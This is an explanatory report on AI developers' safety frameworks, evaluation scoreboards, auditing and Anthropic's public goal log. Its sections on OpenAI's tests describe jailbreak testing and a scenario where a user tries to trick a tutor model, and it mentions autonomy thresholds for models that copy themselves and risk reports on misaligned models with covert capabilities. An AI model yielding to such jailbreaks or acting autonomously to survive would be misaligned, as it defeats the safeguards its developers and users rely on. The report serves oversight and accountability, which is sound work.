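# Public progress tracking and expanded capability evaluations in AI developers' safety frameworks

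## What safety frameworks promise to measure and publish

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. These risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on essential systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, where "frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable current models. Since 2025, some developers have also published test scores or safety goals in records that continue from one model to the next. How much do these records help outsiders hold a company to its own policy?

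### The first frameworks

Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR, an independent tester of AI models. The first framework took effect on September 19, 2023. It covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic modeled the framework's structure on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with the precautions it requires. A system that can only play chess is ASL-1, and Anthropic classified its own Claude 2 as ASL-2. Anthropic admitted that the scheme involved some "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-3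 but not ASL-4, which it promised to define before training any ASL-3 model.

OpenAI (2025) dates its framework to December 2023. Google DeepMind had published its own by the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. Four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025.

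### Threat, threshold, test, safeguard

The twelve policies differ a good deal, but most follow the same line of reasoning. They identify a threat, set a threshold, and then specify a test and a safeguard.

A threat, or threat model, is a plausible way a model's capabilities could lead to serious harm. METR found three threat models more often than any others: help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own development.

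A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for each threat it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines "High" as abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" as abilities that could open new ones. For example, a model reaches High for biological and chemical threats if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

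Developers run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. In one test, the developer might ask the model questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of working biologists. A single test is seldom conclusive, so developers use a set of tests together, called an evaluation suite. A suite might combine the biology questions with a trial in which novices plan an experiment with and without the model's help.

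Test results can mislead in at least two ways. First, they depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, training or more attempts. A model that gets one try at each question may look weaker than it would with a patient user. Anthropic (2026) concedes that some evaluations under its first policy lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, where the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in steps before it answers. Second, a test can become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. If three successive models score 97, 98 and 98 percent, the test cannot show whether the last is more dangerous than the first, and testers need a harder one.

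Most safeguards either protect a model's weights from theft or stop users from misusing the model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Safeguards against misuse include filters that block dangerous requests. When neither kind is ready, a developer can halt the model's release or development. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

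OpenAI went through the whole sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. The company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, then ran more evaluations. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this threshold, which Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described as theoretical until then. The designation obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards during development and before release, and two days later it released the model with tighter protections. OpenAI made all of these judgements itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal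 Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Some thresholds have become less numerical over time. In 2023 Anthropic set one ASL-3 threshold at a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks that a model would need to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and preparation but does not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that fixed tests may miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one.

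*Developing AI Risk Management* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends loose early commitments as a sort of first product, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves. Nuclear regulators can estimate probabilities for a limited set of accidents, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems that do not yet exist, and waiting for it could take decades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the same looseness from outside the companies and finds that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept a commitment. It concludes that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' internal learning than for accountability to outsiders. The two views are compatible, since a policy that a company can keep revising may well suit the company,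 even though outsiders need a version that stays fixed for a while to check whether it kept its commitments.

### Reports, tables and logs

Developers publish their results in several forms, and a reader can learn different things from each.

The most familiar kind of publication is a one-off report at release, usually a system card (also called a model card), in which a developer describes its testing of a model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on the day of the model's release, is a shorter one-off report. Each report covers one model at one moment, so a reader who wants to see a trend has to compare several reports, and the comparison is only reliable if the tests have not changed in between.

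Progress trackers are public records that a developer updates over time with test scores or with results against stated safety goals. OpenAI publishes a running table of scores, adding each new model's results on the same set of tests so readers can easily see whether scores rise or fall. Anthropic keeps a log of dated goals, which records what the company said it would do, by when, and whether it did. In May 2026, it disclosed in the log that it had moved a security target from May 15 to September 30.

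Risk reports have more in common with system cards, but they are published on a regular schedule, regardless of model releases, and cover the risk from all of a developer's relevant models. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and any internal model that it judges to add significantly to certain risks. It must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, as a series of numbered claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

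Developers redact, or remove, some material from these reports before publishing them. For instance, a developer might publish a model's score on a weapons test but black out the step at which the model helped most. Anthropic's stated grounds for redaction include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose the existence of each redaction.

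### When a published result makes a company accountable

A company is accountable for a safety promise only if it states a standard beforehand, others can see the result, someone can check that result, and failure has a consequence.

An invented developer, Larkfield, commits in its framework to adding filters before it releases any model that correctly answers at least 80 percent of 200 questions about virus experiments. Its new model answers 142 correctly, so Larkfield publishes a score of 71 percent and releases the model without filters. The questions are secret because they would help people who want to misuse them, and Larkfield's report omits that the model had one attempt at each question and no search tool. With ten attempts and a search tool, it would have answered 172 correctly, or 86 percent. Outsiders have no way to find this out. If a former employee reveals it anyway, the model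 still stays on sale, because the framework lets the chief executive decide what counts as an adequate test and no law or contract imposes a penalty. Larkfield set its standard in advance, published its result and stated nothing false, but outsiders could not check the test and the company faced no consequences.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to stop scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could follow the matching safety procedures. Its 2026 policy firmly promises delay only in narrower cases involving models able to automate AI research. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Another is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety and that its own precautions fall short of theirs. The company remains free to pause at other times. Anthropic argues that if one developer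 stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, accepts that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company would not keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Developers can also change the frameworks they are judged against. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. The company was tightening its safeguards at the time, so the rewrite may not have weakened the framework, but outsiders can judge that only by comparing the old and new texts. California can now fine a large developer up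 to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### Four levels of assurance

Publishing more would help, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it cannot be enough on its own, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone has to examine those details on the public's behalf, and how thoroughly they can check depends heavily on how much they are allowed to see.

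**Self-report.** The developer runs the tests and writes up the results, and outsiders see only what it publishes. Such reports can be candid. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it also disclosed the gaps in elicitation described above. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The disclosure was to Anthropic's credit, but readers have only the company's word that the list is complete and the lapses minor. At Larkfield, readers see 71 percent.

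In an external review of a self-report, an outside body publishes its judgement of the developer's own report, usually after reading material that the public cannot see. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on its reasoning, conclusions and redactions. The policy requires a full review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight duties at the company, requests one. A reviewer who read Larkfield's unredacted report might notice the single attempts and object that 71 percent is probably too low, but could not say what the right figure was.

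**Outside testing with access** means that outsiders run their own tests on the model, often before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems this way that developers fixed before release. A tester at Larkfield could give the model ten attempts and a search tool, and report 86 percent. But developers usually set the terms of access in private contracts, and can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and whether the findings become public. A tester who sees only the model also cannot tell whether Larkfield put that same version on sale, or who in the company knew about the higher score.

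In an **independent audit**, a body that the developer does not control examines the company against a stated standard, with enough access to check the underlying evidence. At Larkfield, the auditor would read the test logs, compare the tested version with the released one, and ask who decided that one attempt was enough. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a separate scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor takes on trust, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Anthropic's policy provides for a narrower third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time, but would not have to judge whether their conclusions were right.

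## OpenAI's published safety scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to a frequently updated public scorecard of its models' dangers before it had any results to report. The scorecard had four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to act, survive and copy itself without human help. Seventeen months after the framework, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores. The scorecard and the hub measure different things, and OpenAI has changed the tests behind both.

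### The Preparedness scorecard

The plan called for two ratings in each category, each low, medium, high or critical. The first would describe a model without safeguards, which testers had prompted or even trained to behave as dangerously as possible. The second would describe the model with its safeguards in place, so readers could see from any gap between the ratings how much its safety depended on them. OpenAI published a template with invented ratings and with X and Y in place of percentages. It also promised that independent third parties would audit the tests behind the scorecard, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods.

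OpenAI published its first real scorecard, for GPT-4o, in stages. When it released the model on May 13, 2024, it announced only that the model did not exceed medium risk in any category. In late July it added an overall rating of medium to the model's web page. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gave the ratings by category on August 8, almost three months after the model's release: low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion.

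OpenAI also published later ratings alongside model releases. In December 2024, for instance, it put a scorecard at the top of its system card for the o1 model (OpenAI, 2024). The ratings therefore appeared as separate snapshots, not in the frequently updated record OpenAI had planned.

In April 2025 OpenAI renamed the scorecard the Capabilities Report and promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. But it also revised the framework that month in ways that made the old ratings impossible to continue. It removed persuasion, the one category in which GPT-4o had come near medium, and dropped the low and medium levels because they played no part in how it ran the framework. It also dropped the second rating, because rerunning a capability test on a model with safeguards had proved a flawed way to check the safeguards. The company now assesses each safeguard separately.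 That last change seems right to me, but readers can no longer follow the 2023 categories over time.

In the revised framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests for each major release, the results in each category it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, the company will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI has narrowed its promise of audits, and will now work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if that is feasible. This change is not among the twelve listed in the new framework's change log.

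### Four families of tests

OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) on May 14, 2025, so that it could keep sharing test results after a model's launch. The tests fall into four categories, and readers can choose a test and compare several models on it.

For the disallowed content scores, testers send the model requests that OpenAI's policies forbid it to fulfil, such as requests for hateful material or advice on committing crimes. At launch, OpenAI used a standard set of requests and a harder "challenge" set.

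*Jailbreaks* are prompts designed to trick a model into giving an answer it would normally refuse. The ones OpenAI used came from people it had asked to attack its models and from StrongReject, an academic collection of known techniques. For StrongReject, OpenAI reports the model's safety against the most effective tenth of the techniques on each prompt. If testers try 30 techniques, only the three that work best count, so resisting the other 27 does not improve the score.

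OpenAI tests its models for hallucinations, or factual errors, with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about real people. The model must answer without searching the web. OpenAI reports both accuracy and hallucination rate because a model can also decline to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the small model o4-mini answered 24 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 75 percent. Its successor answered slightly fewer correctly (22 percent) but hallucinated on only 26 percent, because it declined to answer far more often.

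*Instruction hierarchy.* A model receives system messages that set its basic rules, developer messages from businesses that build products on it, and user messages. When these conflict, it should prioritize them in that order. In one test, described in the tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, the model must act as a math tutor who never gives away the solution, while a user tries to trick it into doing so. eWeek reported early scores ranging from 0.15 to 0.77 for conflicts between developer and user messages.

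To test how a model handles disallowed content, OpenAI uses an automatic grader to read each answer and reports two measures. The "not_unsafe" score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policies, and the "not_overrefuse" score is the share of harmless requests that the model fulfils. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. GPT-4o scored 0.99 and 0.89 on text, meaning it gave an unsafe answer to about 1 in 100 requests and refused about 11 in 100 harmless ones.

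The grader is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes. If it wrongly marked 1 percent of safe answers as unsafe, a flawless model would score 0.99. OpenAI compared a related grader, which checks facts in ChatGPT's answers, with human reviewers and found that they agreed 75 percent of the time. When OpenAI staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader had tended to catch real errors that the humans missed. Even so, the grader and a human panel could have given the same answers noticeably different scores.

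### What the hub leaves out

None of the four families tests for catastrophic capabilities. OpenAI describes the hub as a "subset" of its safety tests and a "snapshot", and advises readers to also consult its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments. A reader who relied on the hub alone would not learn that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The omission matters because the two kinds of test measure nearly opposite things. A model scores well on the hub if it withholds dangerous help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measures how much help a model could give, so it tests a version that almost never refuses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, the company also used different settings, running the safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, which most users get, and the capability tests at the highest. A model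 could therefore score 0.999 on disallowed content and still be able to give dangerous help with virology to anyone who bypassed its refusals or stole its weights.

At launch, the hub covered models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.5, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. OpenAI (2025) still listed it among its safety resources that October. The tutorial on the hub, which was online by February 2026, includes a set of tests called Production Benchmarks that OpenAI had not yet introduced when the hub opened, so the company must have revised the hub at least once. These accounts do not establish when it last did so or whether the hub now covers the GPT-6 models.

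More recent results are on a separate site. By November 2026, the front page of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* listed system cards and addenda for several GPT-6 models and for image and voice models. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company web pages, recorded in August that OpenAI had reorganized its main safety page, which now sent readers to this site. The site's one large advantage over the hub is that its system cards can include the catastrophic-capability tests. For example, the August card for GPT-5.6 reports that both new models passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for the High level in biology. But readers still have to compare the cards themselves to see any trend.

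OpenAI has no fixed schedule for new results on old models. The closest equivalent is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy it wrote to meet legal requirements. Under that policy, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It may skip the update if the models' abilities have not materially changed or if it will release a stronger model within a month.

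### Ten failures against five

By August 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its standard test of disallowed content was "relatively saturated". Recent models did almost perfectly on it. The jailbreak scores in the same system card have the same problem. On prompts about nonviolent crime, o3 scored 0.985 and GPT-5's reasoning model 0.995. On violence they scored 0.992 and 0.999. Scores this high leave room for improvement only in the third decimal place, where a handful of answers can decide the result.

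Suppose an older model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 1,000 prompts and its successor to 5 of 1,000. Their scores are 0.990 and 0.995, and the company could truthfully announce that failures had halved. But the 1,000 prompts are a sample of the requests people might make, and another sample would have given somewhat different counts. A 95 percent confidence interval allows for this by using a method that captures the true failure rate in 95 percent of repeated samples. Wilson's method, which suits rates close to zero, gives an interval of 0.54 to 1.83 percent for the older model and 0.21 to 1.17 percent for the newer one.

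Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the two samples are independent, the standard error is

√(0.010 × 0.990 / 1,000 + 0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0039.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of 0.76 percentage points around the observed improvement of 0.5 points. The true change could therefore plausibly be anything from an improvement of 1.26 points to a deterioration of 0.26. The failure counts lead to the same conclusion. The two models failed 15 times in total, and if they were equally safe, each failure would be about equally likely to come from either one. Fifteen coin tosses split 10 to 5, or more unevenly, about 30 percent of the time.

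With 10,000 prompts per model and the same failure rates, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.74 points, and the improvement would be hard to dismiss. A tester would need nearly 4,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

It would also help to know which prompts each model failed. If both models faced the same 1,000, only the prompts on which their results differed help show which is safer. In the case most favorable to the newer model, its five failures were all among the older model's ten, leaving five prompts that only the older model failed. Even then, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. Prompts are also rarely independent. If a test applies 20 jailbreaks to each of 50 questions, its 1,000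 prompts carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones would.

OpenAI takes account of noise in its scores. It attributed a slight drop in GPT-5's score on personal data to "natural noise" and declined to count a slight rise in a related category as progress. It also reported statistically significant declines, including one on threatening hate speech in GPT-5's faster model. But its jailbreak table for GPT-5 omits the number of prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the increase from 0.985 to 0.995 is a real gain.

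A finding of "no significant difference" can miss a real decline if the test is small. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1 comparable in safety to GPT-5, and in August 2026 it judged GPT-5.6 comparable to GPT-5.5 Instant in most categories. If a company's five successive models failed 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 of 1,000 prompts, none would be significantly worse than the one before it, and the company could honestly call each comparable to its predecessor. Yet the fifth would be significantly worse than the first, with 2.6 times as many failures. A table of every model's scores on the same unchanged test would reveal a gradual decline that comparisons with only the previous model would miss.

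### Harder tests and a broken trend line

OpenAI responded to saturation with the Production Benchmarks, which it introduced in 2025 with its ChatGPT agent and used again for GPT-5. They consist of multilingual conversations that resemble real use and run for many exchanges. Later system cards describe them as deliberately hard. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

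Scores fell on the new benchmark, as OpenAI had said they would. On threatening hate speech, o4-mini scored 0.724, while recent models had been close to perfect on the old benchmark. Plotting the two scores on one chart would suggest a collapse in safety, though only the test had changed. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI published results on both tests for the same models, which let readers see how the old and new scores relate. It also announced that it would soon stop publishing the old set.

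OpenAI has kept changing the new benchmark. In October 2025 it added further test sets as part of an update on sensitive conversations, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. By August 2026 it was also running simulated conversations about mental health in which an artificial user adapts to the model's replies. Earlier tests checked only whether the final reply broke the rules. In the simulations, OpenAI checks every reply and reports the share that follow the rules, still under the name not_unsafe. A model that breaks the rules only in the last of ten replies scores 0 by the first method and 0.9 by the second.

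OpenAI warns in its August card that policies, graders and data all change, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. For comparison, the company retests a few older models and publishes their results alongside the new ones. These results can differ from those published at launch because OpenAI tests the latest versions of the older models.

Tests built from an older model's failures also bias comparisons in favor of the newer model. Suppose OpenAI collects 500 conversations that went badly with one model and runs them on a successor that is equally safe overall but fails in different places. The successor will probably score higher because the conversations were chosen for the older model's failures. The benchmark still helps engineers check whether they have fixed a known problem, but it is a poor measure of whether users are safer.

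OpenAI has piloted a better way to estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, removed identifying details and used them to make this estimate for the new model. Such estimates could in principle form a lasting trend line, but they would have to allow for changes in what people ask, much as a price index allows for changes in what people buy.

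### What an outsider can recompute

Outsiders can repeat some of OpenAI's tests. SimpleQA and StrongReject are public, and anyone with access to a model can run them. For one of its tests of factual accuracy, OpenAI took questions from two public collections and published its exact instructions to the grader. A careful researcher could therefore catch a large error in those scores. A small discrepancy would be weak evidence of an error, because OpenAI updates its models after launch and the researcher might be testing a different version.

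Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores on disallowed content because they do not have the conversations in the Production Benchmarks or the answers that the grader marked. OpenAI also runs these tests without the extra filters that protect its products, and the public cannot switch those filters off. Anthropic has provided a partial check. In August 2025, it and OpenAI published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found room for improvement, in areas that broadly matched OpenAI's own priorities. Anthropic used different tests, so its results could not confirm any particular figure on the hub.

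OpenAI gives several reasons for publishing selectively. It presents the hub as a way to make its models' safety easier to understand and to encourage openness across the industry, and a short list of tests serves that purpose better than a complete one. It drops tests once they are saturated. Its framework allows redaction for safety and intellectual property, and tests drawn from users' conversations raise privacy questions. Another argument for secrecy is that public prompts could end up in a model's training data, and the model might then pass because it had already seen the test.

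These are good reasons to withhold prompts and answers, but they do not apply to the number of prompts in each test, the number each model failed, or the number of failures two models shared. With those three figures, readers could do the calculation above themselves.

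## Anthropic's public log of safety goals

Anthropic's log tracks the company's own work toward dated goals, rather than how its models behave, as OpenAI's hub does. The log is part of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version also dropped the company's commitment to pause. By late November the log had twelve entries, and Anthropic had closed seven goals, judging six complete and retiring the other.

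### Goals without a penalty

The first Roadmap had eight goals, covering security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Two were due on April 1, 2026, and the last on July 1, 2027. Anthropic also stated how confident it was of meeting several of the goals. For instance, it was "highly confident" of finishing an internal report on data retention, but only moderately confident of automating its search for jailbreaks.

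Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals that the company will openly grade. Missing one does not delay a model. Anthropic relies instead on what it calls a forcing function, a public deadline that pushes people to do work they might otherwise put off. Many of the goals require work from departments that report to different managers, and some conflict with commercial priorities. A security engineer who needs another team's time can point to a date the company's leaders have published.

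Anthropic's main evidence that public safety goals work is its experience with ASL-3, the set of safeguards it switched on in May 2025. The company says its old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are automated filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. But under that policy an unfinished safeguard could stop a launch, so the ASL-3 experience is weaker evidence for goals that cannot stop a launch.

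Anthropic can change the Roadmap at any time. It has said it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Outsiders will find this hard to check because it depends on the company's motives. A company could publish the same explanation whether it dropped a project because it was too difficult or because it found a better use for its engineers. Anthropic's staff are better placed to judge, since all full-time employees receive the unredacted Roadmap, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

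### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic could first use interim measures, such as blocking certain answers, if these gave the same assurance. If they did not, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

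A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic could do this because its models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

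Version 3.0 removed the commitment, apart from the narrower promises of delay described earlier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The board and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, approved the change unanimously.

Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help the industry and governments agree on when AI had become dangerous, but models reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the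 time such studies finished. A company that paused on this evidence would have had trouble persuading others to pause too.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also found the US government more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Anthropic chose not to define the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

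GovAI adds a less flattering reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force a costly pause. Removing the risk of a forced pause may therefore make Anthropic's risk assessments more honest, but it also means they have less effect on what the company does.

The most detailed criticism came in April 2026 from *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still considers them broken, because people had relied on them when making important decisions, and he expects the change to make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. The essay quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but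 that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

In the second part of the essay, thezvi objects that the new rules contain no gate a model must pass before release, and worries that if Anthropic no longer has to prepare for a pause, it will lose the practical ability to pause. The new policy often calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong enough.

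GovAI's analysts were less troubled, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and the footnote had always made the commitment conditional. But they agreed that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn far more attention than a worrying risk report.

The footnote weakens the claim that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but the old and new policies still lead to different decisions in at least one plausible case. Suppose Anthropic and a rival are both a year from building a dangerous model, and neither has adequate safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to hold back unless the rival was about to cross the threshold, and it had to acknowledge the danger if it then went ahead. Under the new policy, neither of Anthropic's main promises to delay applies, because Anthropic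 has no clear lead and its rival has no strong safeguards. thezvi considers this the most likely situation. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons relied heavily on the risks its rivals were already creating, the board and the Trust would have to approve.

The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the dropped commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei answered by listing choices that had cost the company money, including strict filtering of biology requests and the delayed release of its Mythos model.

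### What happened to each goal

The table below combines the log with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which archives the wording of goals the company has finished or changed. The table covers twelve goals, including two that Anthropic added in April and two that it added in October. As of November 24, the latest entries date from October 19.

| Goal | First target | What Anthropic recorded | Status |
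|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects under way by April 2 | Completed |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Report finished March 29; no new goal followed | Completed, not renewed |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase | May 15, 2026 | Target moved to September 30; "broadly achieved", without matching physical controls | Delayed, then completed |
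| Prototype for tracing outputs to a model's weights | September 30, 2026 | Prototype built; project renamed | Completed |
| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Met by the Advanced AI Framework, as logged July 8 | Completed |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Wording changed July 10; goal dropped October 19 | Reworded, then retired |
| Outdo the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6 | Completed early |
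| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | No entry | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | No entry | Open |
| Improve security across the board | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added October 19 | Open, expanded |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Set October 19 | Added |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Set October 19 | Added |

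The first two entries, both dated April 2, reported early successes. Anthropic had promised to start one to three "moonshot" security projects, and it chose two. One, from its published list of seven candidates, was a mock secure research environment, a small-scale trial of how its researchers would work under extreme security, for example on isolated networks. The other, which was not on the list, was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that anyone checking them can trace them to a particular set of weights. If an attacker secretly altered the model, the signatures would no longer match.

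The second entry concerned data retention. Anthropic lets many customers use its models without having their data stored, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. The company had promised an internal report on the problem by April 1 and finished it on March 29. Within six weeks it would either set a new goal or announce that it was not doing so.

On May 5, Anthropic announced that it would not set a dated public goal for its work on data retention. It explained that it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models and did not need such a goal to keep the project moving. This met the terms of the original goal, and the reason makes sense if a deadline exists only to motivate staff. But Anthropic also wants the Roadmap to show customers and policymakers where its safety practices are heading, and without a date they could no longer see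 when the work was due or tell whether it was late.

The same day, Anthropic moved the first phase of the mock research environment from May 15 to September 30. It had diverted staff and other resources to its broader goal of improving security everywhere, which it expected to do more good. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. The explanation is unusually specific for a missed deadline, and Anthropic published it ten days before the original date. Outsiders cannot tell how many staff Anthropic moved or what they achieved on the broader goal.

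Anthropic's policy goal called for "ambitious" proposals to manage AI risks worldwide, with requirements that become stricter as the risks grow. On July 8, the company counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting this goal. The framework, dated June (Anthropic, 2026), proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and disclose the results. It also proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Anyone can read the framework and judge whether it is ambitious, but Anthropic had not defined the word, so any serious proposal would probably have met the goal.

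Two days later Anthropic reworded its alignment goal, which concerned Claude's Constitution, the document describing the character and principles it wants its models to have. It had promised to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new text, either internally or publicly. Anthropic called this a clarification, and there is little point in publishing a draft that no deployed model was trained on, but the change can give the company months longer to publish. If Anthropic revised the text on March 1 and first deployed a model trained on it on July 1, the old wording could have required publication by May 30, while the new deadline would be September 29.

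The last July entry corrected a typo. The Roadmap's main text had given September 15 as the deadline for the mock research environment, while the log gave September 30. Without the log, a reader who noticed the new date might have suspected a second delay.

Anthropic added five more entries on October 19. It believed it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the mock research environment. It had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow its researchers down, and it had listed the controls it would need. It had not focused on matching physical security, which was in the project description, because it prioritized other work.

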